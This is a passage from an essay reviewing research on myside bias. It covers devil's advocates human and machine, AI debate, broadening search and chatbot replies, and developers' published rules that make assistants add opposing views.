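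The bus user also has a view to defend, unlike these participants. Hardly anyone has strong feelings about the personalities of firefighters, and Siebert and Siebert warn against assuming that the results apply to topics people care about. Edwards and Smith's results suggest that a committed supporter would look for flaws in an assistant's objections. The supporter might be less critical of objections they had thought of themselves. If so, the advantage of supplied arguments would shrink as commitment grew, but this too is a conjecture.

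The difficulty of producing arguments may matter even more when they support the user's own side. The backfire occurs with arguments for either side. In the experiments by Sanna, Schwarz and Small, people who listed many reasons for the outcome that had happened came to see it as less likely. Sanna and Schwarz (2004) propose that listing 12 thoughts about how to succeed, which is hard, has the same effect as listing three thoughts about how to fail.

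A supporter of free buses who tried to write ten arguments unaided might run out after six and begin to wonder whether the case was as strong as they had thought. They would not have this experience if a language model wrote the list for them. One-sided help may therefore raise confidence partly by removing a difficulty that would have limited it, even when the user already knew most of the arguments. An experiment could test this by having people either write ten supporting arguments or read ten written by a model, and measuring their certainty before and after.

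The ease with which a model finds reasons would also be misleading. When people struggle to think of reasons, that is weak evidence that there are few good ones, but a model can quickly find ten for nearly any policy.

### Whether the effect spreads or lasts

Axt and To call considering the opposite or an alternative "a widely successful debiasing strategy". Their narrative review doesn't combine the results into an average effect, and it gives little indication of how large a benefit to expect. They also list the strategy among the techniques that researchers had not yet applied to discrimination between social groups, so there are gaps in where it has been tested, even within psychology.

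Nearly all of these experiments asked people the consider-the-opposite question and measured their judgement within minutes. They show that the question can help someone who has just been asked it. The evidence is mixed on whether training leads people to ask it themselves. Axt and To describe an interactive course that showed people their own confirmation bias, gave them feedback and explained the bias in videos. The course reduced the bias in a new setting, and business students who had taken it did better on a case study that often leads people to seek confirmation. A game that provoked confirmation bias and gave players feedback had lasting effects on other biases too. But these programmes combined several elements, so their effects can't be attributed to considering the opposite alone.

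Other skills have not carried over to new tasks. Weather forecasters are very accurate about the chance of rain, yet in one study they were more overconfident than university students on general-knowledge questions. In another study, training in logic improved people's reasoning only when it included both abstract principles and examples to practise on. Perkins's four-week course in arguing against one's own position helped pupils, but the results don't show how long the habit lasted.

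Axt and To cite a list of requirements for such training, including plenty of practice, a clear measure of success and feedback on each task. Weather forecasters get all of these, because they can check each forecast against whether it rained. Someone forming an opinion on free buses gets almost none of them and may never learn which of their reasons were bad.

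## Devil's advocates, human and machine

Someone who struggles to think of objections to their own plan can ask another person for them. From 1587, the Catholic Church had an official, the devil's advocate, who argued against each candidate for sainthood, for example by claiming that the candidate's miracles were fraudulent. Management researchers later turned the idea into a procedure for group decisions, in which someone is assigned to argue against the favoured position, whether or not they believe the objections.

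### A critic or a rival plan

*Dialectical Approach*, a guide to techniques for generating ideas, describes the usual steps. After someone proposes a plan, an appointed critic checks it for inconsistencies, inaccuracies and irrelevant points. The critic then writes a report or confronts the plan's author in front of the decision-makers, who accept, change or reject the plan.

A related method, dialectical inquiry, requires a full rival plan. Skills Converged's *Brainstorming Exercise Dialectic Inquiry* has one group present a proposal and another present a counter-proposal to a group of reviewers, and then all three groups work out conclusions together. If the proposal were free buses, a devil's advocate could point out that it doesn't replace the fare money and stop there. Under dialectical inquiry, the other group would have to develop an alternative, such as keeping the fares and running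 more buses, and defend the assumption that passengers mind waiting more than paying.

The management researcher Richard Cosier considers this requirement the basic difference between the methods, and suggests that a critic alone might bring the same benefits, which would save a lot of work. But Skills Converged warns that a critic who is only negative can get a good idea rejected.

Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both seem to improve decisions. *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, 1986) compared them with ordinary consensus discussion in the laboratory. Groups that used either method made better recommendations and identified better assumptions, but the consensus groups were more satisfied and accepted their decisions more readily. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger,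 Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) found much the same with middle managers, and no difference in decision quality between the two methods.

One reason may be that argument brings out what individual members know. In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) reported that groups using either method made significantly better recommendations than their members did on average when working alone, while the consensus groups did not.

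Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory studies compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with giving people an expert's plan and no criticism of it. Devil's advocacy led to better results than the expert's plan alone, while the evidence for dialectical inquiry was less clear. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counts 52 studies over fifty years and reports that experiments favour devil's advocacy, whereas case and field studies support dialectical inquiry. The experiments mostly used students and the field studies practising managers, whose leaders also took part in the process, so it is hard to say what causes the difference.

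### Assigned and authentic dissent

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has long doubted that an assigned critic can replace authentic dissent, meaning disagreement from someone who holds the opposing view. She and her colleagues published two experiments on this in 2001, which she describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

In one experiment, four people sat at a table divided by partitions and communicated by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, choosing from eight bands that rose in steps of $75,000. Everyone started below $150,000. The experimenters had written all the messages in advance. In them, two of the other three members agreed with the participant. Depending on the condition, the third also agreed, argued for high compensation as their own opinion, or argued for it because the experimenter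 had asked them to play devil's advocate. The arguments for high compensation were identical in both cases.

Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced an authentic dissenter listed the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and they considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their original position. This measure is close to Perkins's count of myside arguments, and Nemeth concludes that people facing a devil's advocate seem to convince themselves that they were right all along. But she compares them with people who faced an authentic dissenter, which doesn't show that a devil's advocate left people more one-sided than they would have been with no dissenter.

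The other experiment tested whether the devil's advocate's own beliefs matter. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and in every group an accomplice typed the same scripted objections. In some groups the accomplice posed as an authentic dissenter. In the rest, the experimenter had asked the accomplice to play devil's advocate, and the other members knew that the accomplice disagreed with the objections, knew that the accomplice agreed with them, or didn't know the accomplice's view. Participants then suggested as many solutions as they could.

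People came up with more solutions, and more creative ones, after authentic dissent. The three versions of the devil's advocate didn't differ on any measure. So even when everyone knew the accomplice believed the objections, the experimenter's request was enough to remove the benefit.

Nemeth argues that people interact differently with someone who is playing a part because they can't change that person's mind. "You can't argue with the person who's pretending", she says in the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. An assigned critic also shows none of the courage it takes to disagree with a group, and this courage helps make the others consider that they may be wrong.

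The Church has used authentic dissent too. It abolished the traditional office of devil's advocate in 1983, but when it considered Mother Teresa for sainthood, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. It heard his argument and decided it was irrelevant.

These results are compatible with the research on business strategy. Schweiger and his colleagues compared an assigned critic with a group seeking consensus, while Nemeth compared one with a real dissenter. An assigned critic could easily be better than no critic and worse than a real dissenter. Nemeth also measured thoughts and solutions, and a group that produces more ideas doesn't necessarily choose a better one.

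An assigned critic may also work best when some real disagreement already exists. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, had groups of three repeatedly divide money between two alternatives, to see whether they would keep putting it into a losing one. Groups did this less when they had both a devil's advocate and members who had started with different preferences.

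### Which kind of dissenter a language model resembles

A language model that argues against free buses because the user told it to is a devil's advocate in Nemeth's sense, and the user knows that it is objecting on request. Giving the model its own settled opinion wouldn't obviously help, because in her second experiment it made no difference whether the accomplice was known to believe the position once someone had asked the accomplice to argue for it. A model also risks nothing by disagreeing, and it may give way as soon as the user objects, whereas Nemeth stresses that effective dissenters are persistent.

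Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) are more optimistic. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, they point out that people often argue badly for a view they don't hold, and may worry that the group will reject them for it. A model has neither problem, and they describe the viewpoints it would present as "genuine". But Nemeth's experiments used the same script for the devil's advocate and the authentic dissenter, so the quality of the arguments can't explain the gap she found between them. A model that argues well would fix a different weakness of human devil's advocates.

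How much this matters depends on whether the objections are meant to change someone's mind or to prompt them to think of more considerations themselves. Costello and colleagues' participants believed a conspiracy theory less after arguing with a chatbot, so a source doesn't need conviction to change someone's mind. But Costello and colleagues didn't measure whether participants then came up with more considerations of their own, which is where Nemeth found the difference.

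When a model objects without being asked, it is harder to classify the objection as role-played or sincere. The user didn't assign the model the role of devil's advocate, but may suspect that the developer did. An experiment could test how users interpret such objections by showing everyone the same ones, telling some people that the model was instructed to disagree and others that it was giving its own assessment, and then asking them all to list their thoughts. The studies that labelled a chatbot as human or AI don't answer this question, because they varied who people thought was arguing, not whether people thought the arguer was sincere.

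### Machine critics in group discussions

Chiang and colleagues ran the most detailed test of a model as devil's advocate. They put 350 people into 120 groups, nearly all with three members, and had each group predict whether eight criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Everyone made their own prediction first, then saw an algorithm's prediction and discussed the case. The majority's final answer became the group's decision. The researchers had deliberately trained the algorithm on data that left out Black defendants with few previous offences. Its accuracy was 66% overall and 48% for those defendants.

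Some groups had no critic. The others had one of four, all running on GPT-3.5, which was already an old model at the time. Each critic opposed either the majority's first opinion or the algorithm's prediction, and either posted three short criticisms at the start or joined the discussion. Critics that joined the discussion classified each message a person wrote and replied only when it gave a reason for the position they opposed, challenging the reasoning in a sentence or two.

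| Critic's target | How it took part | Groups | Accuracy compared with no critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's opinion | Three criticisms at the start | 23 | No significant difference |
| Majority's opinion | Joined the discussion | 17 | No significant difference |
| Algorithm's prediction | Three criticisms at the start | 28 | No significant difference |
| Algorithm's prediction | Joined the discussion | 28 | Higher by 0.135 standard deviations |

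The only significant improvement was small, probably no more than about seven percentage points in accuracy, and only just below the significance threshold (*p* = 0.047). With four designs tested, a result this close to the threshold could well be chance. The gain also came mainly on ordinary cases. Groups most needed a critic when the algorithm judged a defendant badly, and in those cases the interactive critic didn't reliably stop them from following the algorithm.

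The critic of the majority, which had no measurable effect, corresponds to an assistant that objects to the bus user's own opinion. The critic of the algorithm corresponds to a second model that objects to what the assistant has just said, such as its ten arguments for free buses. People may be more willing to listen to criticism of a machine's advice than of their own view. The evidence for this is thin, because the direct comparison of the two targets fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.064), and only 17 groups had an interactive critic of the majority. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the model's arguments against the majority were unconvincing, or that they lowered people's confidence and so their willingness to talk.

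Groups with the interactive critic of the algorithm wrote about 200 more words than groups without a critic. They made the most accurate decisions, yet they rated their own performance lowest. They also rated the usefulness of their teammates' information 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in groups without a critic. So a critic may improve a decision while making people feel they are doing badly. The critic also repeated itself, and some people learned to ignore it.

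### Speaking for people who already disagree

Sometimes a group already includes someone who sincerely disagrees but is too junior to speak up. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) tested a model that played devil's advocate in groups with a junior member. One junior member said afterwards, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." But the junior members saw little effect on the groups' decisions, and one thought that if the outcome would be the same, it would be better to save the energy and decide without AI.

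*Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) proposes that the junior member privately send their own objections to the system, which presents them to the group as if it had come up with them. This protects the member but makes authentic dissent look like role-play. The others don't know that a colleague believes the objection, and according to Nemeth, that knowledge is what makes people think harder.

A successor, *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), compared two approaches. In one condition, GPT-4o worked out the majority's opinion from a running summary of the discussion and wrote its own counterarguments. In the other, it also paraphrased private messages from the minority member, and a separate component checked for repetition. The model's own counterarguments broadened the discussion and improved the atmosphere. Relaying the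 member's messages often made people feel less safe and less satisfied, although it was meant to protect them. Anonymity may not reassure someone much in a small group, where the others can probably guess who disagrees.

Other recent designs move towards dialectical inquiry. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), a group chooses between job applicants, and the model is instructed to name the group's current favourite, pick a rival, and give strong reasons for the rival in no more than 75 words. It must not invent facts about the applicants or say which qualities matter most. These restrictions deal with the risks that a machine critic will make up evidence to fill its role or push the group towards its own values.

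### Several models that argue with each other

An assistant could also stage a whole debate for the user. *Argumentative Experience* (2024), by Li Shi and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin, describes a system in which a language model plays several personas who debate a controversial topic. Each participant used both this system and an ordinary search system while the researchers tracked their eye movements. The debate system led people to look for more varied information, and it did more to reduce their confirmation bias and their conviction in their initial beliefs. Weaker conviction is an improvement only if people were too sure to begin with, which is often impossible to check on controversial topics.

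Questions with a right answer avoid this problem, and researchers have run debates on such questions to study how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, read a debate in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and chose again. Some then discussed the debate with two more models, each assigned to defend one of the statements. The share who were right rose from 50.5% to 54.3% after the debate and to 57.1% after the discussion, but neither rise was significant. Discussion with other people did not improve accuracy either, which was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after the discussion. Adding up the votes of people who had read the debate separately raised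 accuracy more, from 43.1% to 62.5%.

The same field offers the best evidence on whether people judge better with two opposing advisers than with one. The single adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can ask it questions. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early study. Its debaters could see a story that the judges could not. Human judges answered 88% of questions about the story correctly, compared with a baseline of 60%. The table lists studies that compared one adviser with two. Where the table gives two figures, they are the judges' accuracy before and after hearing the advice.

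| Study | Advisers | One adviser | Two opposing advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) | People | 74% | 84% |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | Language models | 80% | 78% |
| Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | GPT-4o | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

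In the 2023 study, debate between models had no advantage, partly because those models were poor at quoting the story and at arguing convincingly for a wrong answer. In the 2026 study, the people who read a debate improved from 41.3% to 57.6%, but some of that gain may be a return to chance, because they started well below the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages imply about 92 judges for debate and 80 for the single adviser. The rise is statistically significant, but with so few judges, the final 57.6% is not significantly above either chance or the single adviser's 48.8%.

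Rahman and colleagues provide the most relevant comparison, because their 68 judges had strong prior beliefs. Half accepted the scientific mainstream on COVID-19 and half were sceptical of it. They judged specific claims about the disease over 896 sessions. Debate beat the single adviser by 15.2 percentage points among the mainstream judges. The gap was 4.7 points among the sceptics, which could be due to chance.

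Debate's advantage over a single adviser came mainly from making the mainstream judges less likely to be talked out of correct answers, because they heard the other side. By a calculation from the paper's figures, debate corrected 43% of their initially wrong answers and the single adviser corrected 42%. But judges abandoned 36% of their correct answers after hearing one adviser, and only 13% after a debate.

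The single adviser sometimes argued for what the judge already thought, as the bus user's assistant does. In those cases accuracy barely changed, rising from 60.0% to 61.3%, and 81% of the judges who had started out wrong stayed wrong. An adviser who disagreed with the judge had a much stronger influence. When the adviser was right, 75% of the mistaken judges switched to the correct answer, and when it was wrong, about half of the judges who had been right gave up their answer. An assistant that always took the other side would therefore correct more errors than an agreeable one, but would also cause many more.

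Both models in a debate are playing roles, and the debates still helped these judges. Authenticity therefore doesn't seem necessary when someone has to decide whether a claim is true and can compare the arguments for and against it. The bus user has a different task, because a good decision about free buses may depend on an option that neither side has mentioned. Nemeth's authentic dissenters helped people think of such options, but none of the debate studies measured whether debates do too.

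## Reminding the user or broadening the reply

Few people who ask for ten arguments in favour of free buses want to read a debate. Two lighter remedies, which leave the exchange almost unchanged, are to remind the user that the opposite question would have brought a different answer, or to have the assistant answer a broader question than the one it received. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) tested both in 21 studies with 9,906 people, first with search engines and then with chatbots.

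### Slanted questions from people who want to learn

In the first study, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics, such as the health effects of caffeine and the future of gas prices, and wrote a search term they would use to learn more. A coder who did not know the hypothesis scored the direction of each term. Most terms were neutral, and the share that leaned one way ranged from 9% for crime rates to 34% for the economic effects of coronavirus. But the terms tended to lean towards what the person already believed, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.24. The correlation was 0.34 among 713 other people, who each chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about.

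Only 8% of those 713 people said they had worded their search to confirm a belief, and excluding that 8% barely changed the correlation. Some people may not notice or admit that they want confirmation, but the result suggests that much of the slant is unintended. Someone who didn't mean to ask a one-sided question may welcome a broader answer, but the bus user, who asked for one side on purpose, may not.

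To test how slanted search terms affect beliefs, the researchers assigned 1,658 people to search Google for one of two opposite phrases, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". On all six topics, the two groups' beliefs afterwards differed in the direction of their assigned phrases, by 0.29 standard deviations for crime rates and up to 1.39 for nuclear energy. The search results caused the difference, not the wording of the phrase. When 251 people saw identical results that they thought came from different caffeine searches, their beliefs did not differ.

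The effect extended to a small decision. Dutch students searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, then chose an energy drink to take home. After reading about benefits, 52% took the caffeinated one, compared with 36% after reading about risks.

Chatbot replies had a similar effect. In one study, 774 people each read a ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) reply to one of two opposite queries. The two groups' beliefs ended up about half a standard deviation apart on gas prices, crime rates and nuclear energy, and differed significantly on caffeine. The replies had this effect even though they mentioned the other side. For example, the reply on caffeine's benefits included a warning that too much can cause insomnia and a fast heartbeat.

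In Chicago Booth Review's *Should AI Disagree with You?* (2026), Urminsky describes the typical reply as about three paragraphs that answer the question, then a brief caveat. He concludes that the caveat "is not enough". By the same reasoning, a closing sentence about lost fare money would do little for the bus user. But the study included no replies without a caveat, so it can't show whether the caveats reduced the effect.

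These experiments probably exaggerate the problem in everyday use, because the researchers assigned slanted queries and most people write neutral ones. In a further study, 751 people rated their beliefs about caffeine and wrote their own search term. Half then searched with that term, and the rest with "caffeine health benefits and risks". For every point of difference between two people's ratings beforehand, an average of 0.64 points remained after they used their own terms and 0.55 after the balanced search.

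That difference is statistically significant but small. The direction of people's search terms accounted for 0.045 of the 0.64, or about 7%. Most of the rest came from people continuing to believe what they already believed, which changing the query or the reply might not affect.

### Reminding the user

People might correct a one-sided search themselves if they searched again. Leung and Urminsky tested this with 130 people, half of whom did a second caffeine search before giving their final opinion. The correlation between first and last beliefs was 0.73 for people who searched twice and 0.58 for people who searched once. The difference could be due to chance, and a study this small could also have missed a modest benefit. Nobody told participants to search for something different, and Dolan (2025), in *Scientists show how you’re unknowingly sealing yourself in an information bubble*, reports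 that they used similar terms the second time. Asking the assistant for ten more arguments in favour of free buses would be a similar second search.

A more specific reminder worked better. The researchers assigned 431 people to search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine. Before the search, the researchers asked half of them to imagine searching for the other phrase and to think about what they might have believed as a result. This applies the consider-the-opposite instruction to the query. The others answered the same question only after rating their beliefs, so it could not have influenced those ratings.

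Without the early reminder, people who had searched for benefits rated caffeine at 5.16 on a seven-point scale and people who had searched for risks rated it at 3.49, a gap of 1.67 points. With the reminder, the ratings were 4.76 and 3.89, a gap of 0.87. Leung and Urminsky emphasise that the reminder did not close the gap, and say such prompts have limited efficacy. That seems a little harsh, given that a single question cut the gap by 48%. Enke's on-screen reminder about missing numbers had a similar effect.

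The result may not carry over fully to ordinary use. People learned from the question that an opposite search existed and might have changed their minds, so some may have guessed the purpose and moderated their answers. They also knew that someone else had picked their search term, and people who choose their own may find the slant harder to see. The study also doesn't show whether the question works when people see it between reading the results and making up their minds, which is when a chatbot could most easily ask it.

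An assistant can also remind the user throughout a conversation. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), by the research organisation the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), compared an assistant that gave advice with one that only encouraged people to reflect. Both assistants ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and participants in these two groups had to send at least one message before answering each question. A third group could consult the advising assistant if they wished, and a control group had no assistant. The final sample was 3,793 adults in the UK and the US.

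The questions tested well-known biases other than myside bias. In one, people had booked a hotel room for a club meeting and then learned that a better room was available free. In the control group, the share who stuck with the hotel was 29 percentage points higher when they had paid $300 than when they had paid a $30 deposit. The advising assistant reduced this difference to 16 points, while the reflective one did not change it significantly. In another, a taxi driver took the more reliable of two routes and was either lucky or unlucky. Bad luck made people in the control group 32 points more likely to switch to the less reliable route next time, compared with 10 points with the advising assistant. The reflective assistant was significantly less effective than the advising one.

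The advice could also do harm. One question offered magazine subscriptions, sometimes including a poor-value option designed to make an expensive one look attractive. The advising assistant identified the trick but often recommended the expensive subscription, creating a bias that the control group had not shown. The reflective assistant did better on a pair of moral dilemmas, making people's answers more consistent, but only when they saw the dilemmas in one particular order.

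Drop-out weakens all of these comparisons. Only 65% of attentive participants finished with the reflective assistant and 70% with the advising one, compared with 94% of the control group. The people who stayed may have been more patient or more interested in AI. When BIT took the assistants away and gave people two similar problems, those who had used an assistant were no less biased than the control group, which suggests that a reminder would have to appear every time.

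### Broadening the reply

Leung and Urminsky tested the other remedy, broadening the reply, by building their own search engine and secretly changing its results. In one study, 333 people wrote a search term about caffeine and saw Google results for their own term, for benefits, for risks, or for both. People who saw benefits had the most favourable opinion of caffeine, those who saw both were in the middle, and those who saw either risks or the results for their own term had the least favourable.

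A milder version alternated results for the person's own search term with results for a balanced term. Among 193 people, it raised the average opinion of caffeine from 4.22 to 4.72.

The researchers then built two chatbots on ChatGPT and had 793 people ask them about the effect of age on mental abilities. They told one chatbot to give the most relevant and accurate answer, and the other to give a balanced view with pros and cons and multiple perspectives. They told both to keep to about 250 words, so the second could not be broader just by being longer.

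People's beliefs about how thinking changes with age averaged 3.98 after the broad reply and 3.40 after the narrow one, where higher numbers are more positive. The difference is about 0.4 standard deviations, calculated from the paper's test statistic. People rated the two replies as about equally useful and relevant, which is encouraging for developers who worry that users will dislike broader answers. But each person saw only one reply, and they had asked to learn about a subject. The bus user, who asked for ten arguments for free buses, would notice straight away if half of them were against.

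A system can also broaden the question before answering it. When Leung and Urminsky typed "nuclear energy is good" into an AI-assisted version of Microsoft's Bing, it searched for "nuclear energy pros and cons" instead. Urminsky says that slanted queries no longer pushed beliefs apart on the topics where Bing did this. But Bing did not broaden queries consistently, and slanted queries about caffeine still pushed beliefs apart. Rewriting the query is a more thorough remedy than adding a caveat because supporters and opponents get the same answer, but it also overrides what they asked for.

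### Whether broader replies make people more accurate

The chatbot study shows that a broader reply can change what people believe, not that it makes their beliefs more accurate. Some mental abilities decline with age and others hold up well, so no point on the scale is obviously correct. The study also compared average beliefs after the conversation, and both averages could have moved without prior opinions mattering any less. A chatbot that told everyone older people think perfectly well could have produced the same result. The caffeine study in which people rated their beliefs before and after searching is better evidence about myside bias, and it found a small effect.

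Other research on searching has found both gains and losses in accuracy. In the first of several studies in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, people who searched online to check a news story were 7.2 percentage points more likely to rate true stories as true, but also 5.7 points more likely to rate false or misleading ones as true. *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?* reports an experiment in which searching reduced a mistaken belief related to Koreans living in Japan. The belief weakened whatever goal the researchers had given people, and weakened most among those who were inclined to hold it and had searched with a slanted goal. But searching also made people's feelings towards South Korea and Koreans in Japan more negative.

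The quality of the added material probably explains much of this variation. Urminsky says broadening helps only if the extra information is as good as what it supplements. Someone who searches for Barack Obama's birthplace already gets the right answer, and a broader search might add conspiracy theories.

Most of the topics were also ones that people don't feel strongly about. Leung told Dolan that the benefits depend on a prior belief influencing the query, the system giving different answers to queries with different slants, and the belief being open to change. She expects that people may resist changing political beliefs that define their identity. This may be too pessimistic for ordinary policy questions, since the chatbots tested by Hackenburg and colleagues shifted the views of people who had disagreed with them. But those chatbots argued at length, and a balanced reply gives the opposing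 case much less space.

### Asking the model to consider the opposite

The user or developer can also direct the consider-the-opposite instruction at the model. Besides his example about too much choice, Hills tried his follow-up question, "could you be wrong?", on two known weaknesses of language models. In the first test, ChatGPT had to assign words to Sara or John, and gave Sara "home" and "children" and John "salary" and "career". After the follow-up, its reply attributed these choices to gender stereotypes. In the second, it answered a medical question about a disorder of an organ that does not exist. After the follow-up, its reply described the disorder as seemingly fictional.

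Hills found comparable results with Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models, and recommends repeating the question until the model offers no more criticisms. But a model can probably always produce another criticism, so a long list of doubts is little indication of how doubtful the answer is. He also doesn't quantify how often the criticisms were correct.

*Failing to Falsify* tests this more systematically with a version of Wason's number puzzle. The models had 45 turns to find a hidden rule, and on each turn they guessed the rule and proposed a set of three numbers. With one prompt, "think in opposites", the model had to take a property of its last set and build a new set with the opposite property. With the other, "dual goal", it had to look for two rules, DAX and MED, as in the version of the puzzle that, by Klayman and Ha's account, had helped people. The table gives the average share of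 puzzles solved, calculated from the paper's results for each model.

| Models | No added prompt | Think in opposites | Dual goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six that reasoned before answering | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five that answered directly | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The prompts clearly helped the reasoning models but had mixed results for the others. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, improved only from 73% to 78%, so current models may have little left to gain on this puzzle.

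The researchers also trained models on the tests the models had proposed under the "think in opposites" prompt, so that they would behave this way without the prompt. After this training, a small model also got better at correcting its mathematical mistakes. When told that its answer was wrong and given up to five more attempts, it solved 60% of the problems on one competition test, up from 33% before training. A larger model did not improve significantly.

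Similar instructions have less consistent effects on other biases. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested debiasing prompts on three older models. They report that scores improved by 40.5 points on a measure of whether a model favours the first option in a list, and by 5.9 points on avoiding social stereotypes. On judgement biases, such as anchoring and sticking with a failing investment, the models did 4.4 points worse. Each figure compares a neutral version of a prompt with a biased one, so it doesn't show how much adding the instruction to an ordinary prompt would help.

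More detailed instructions can make answers less rational. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) reports that telling models to act as rational investors helped modestly on questions about gains, losses and probabilities, while a four-step guide to rational behaviour did not help. Giving the models the main findings of a classic paper on how people depart from rationality reduced rational answers by about 29%, which *Behavioral Economics of AI* attributes to information overload.

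Imitation is another possible explanation. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, gave models summaries of research on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The more loss aversion a summary reported, the more the model showed in its own choices, even when the text described it as a bias. However, they had told the models to answer using only the information provided, which must have encouraged copying. Still, the result suggests that a developer who wants balanced replies should not start with a long description of how people favour their own side.

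Guided revision may be safer, because the model has an answer to work on. In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) adapted five methods that reduce prejudice in people and gave them to models as examples, as training material or as a guide for revising their own answers. Revision, with or without the training, ranked highest on average across five tests of social bias. Guided revision resembles Hills's follow-up question, but the system can apply it without waiting for the user to ask.

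None of these tests measured whether a model gave users arguments they had left out, or what users then believed.

### Who has to act, and when

The remedies differ in how much they rely on the user, and the researchers judged them by different outcomes.

| Remedy | Who acts | When | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second search | User | After the first results | Correlation between first and last beliefs | No weaker |
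| Imagining the opposite search | User, when reminded | Before searching | Gap between people given opposite search terms | 1.67 → 0.87 points |
| Asking "could you be wrong?" | User | After the reply | What the model added | Relevant doubts in three examples |
| "Think in opposites" | User or developer | While the model works | Puzzles solved by reasoning models | 42% → 55% |
| Replacing the query with a balanced one | Search provider | Before the results appear | Later difference per point of earlier difference | 0.64 → 0.55 points |
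| Telling a chatbot to cover several perspectives | Developer | Before the conversation | Average belief afterwards | 3.40 → 3.98 |

Leung and Urminsky conclude that changing the algorithm works better than prompting the user. Their experiments don't establish this directly, because none tested both remedies on the same people with the same measure. The reminder nearly halved the gap between opposite searches, but nobody measured that gap with the broad chatbot. Giving everyone the same balanced results would close the gap completely, while a chatbot that still responds to each person's wording might not.

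The better argument for changing the system is that it reaches people who would never think to ask. Someone who is sure that free buses are a good idea has little reason to wonder how the assistant would have answered the opposite question, or to ask it if it could be wrong. Changing when people use the assistant might also help, as it did when Zhi and colleagues gave some writers a chatbot only late in the task, but that too relies on the user or on someone managing their access.

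A "Search Broadly" button, which would give users wider results on request, falls somewhere between the two routes. In a survey of 101 people, 84% were interested in having one. Urminsky suspects that people might not press it very often, but he thinks seeing it on the screen would still usefully remind them that their results are only one possible selection.

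## Opposing views as a built-in default: developers' rules and objections

A "Search Broadly" button helps only the people who press it. A developer could instead give the assistant a balanced default, a built-in rule that replies include the main opposing considerations even when the user doesn't ask for them. Anthropic already has a rule like this in its consumer chat apps. OpenAI has one for open questions, but apparently not for requests like the bus user's.

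### What the developers tell their models

Anthropic publishes the system prompts it gives Claude in its apps. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian page that reproduces the prompts in English, includes the version of 9 November 2026. In that version, Anthropic tells Claude that when asked to argue for a political, ethical, policy or empirical position, it should give the strongest case supporters could make and present it as theirs. Claude should refuse only if the position is very extreme, such as one that endangers children. If it makes the case, it should end its answer with "opposing perspectives or empirical disputes, even for positions it agrees with".

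Free buses are a policy, so under this rule the user who asked about them should get ten arguments in favour, followed by some mention of the opposing view. Anthropic doesn't specify how many opposing points Claude should give, how strong they should be, or whether Claude may rebut them.

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system prompts* (2026) has a shorter version of the rule with the same date. Anthropic's German page *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) also includes the rule, in a prompt dated 1 September 2026. By mid-November, Anthropic had released models newer than all three.

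The Opus 5 prompt has separate instructions for questions about politicians and parties. If someone asks where a candidate stands, Claude should describe the candidate's record and positions without volunteering arguments for or against. If someone asks for a critique or a defence, Claude should give a full one and then summarise the other side's strongest arguments in a few sentences.

The published prompts don't cover every use of Claude. Willison notes that Anthropic publishes them for its consumer apps but not for Claude Code or Claude Cowork, its tools for programming and office work. Companies that build products on Claude also write their own prompts. Training might produce similar behaviour without any prompt, since Anthropic trains Claude partly on a "constitution", a statement of how it wants the model to behave. But outsiders can check a written prompt much more easily than the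 effects of training.

In the 27 October 2025 version of the Model Spec, the document that sets out its intentions for its models, OpenAI (2025) tells them to be objective by default. On subjects with several perspectives, a model should give the best arguments for each position, with attention in proportion to how widely people accept it and how well the evidence supports it. In one example, a user asks whether taxes on the wealthy should rise, and the model answers with a paragraph of benefits and a paragraph of drawbacks. The question "Should buses be free?" would presumably get a similar reply.

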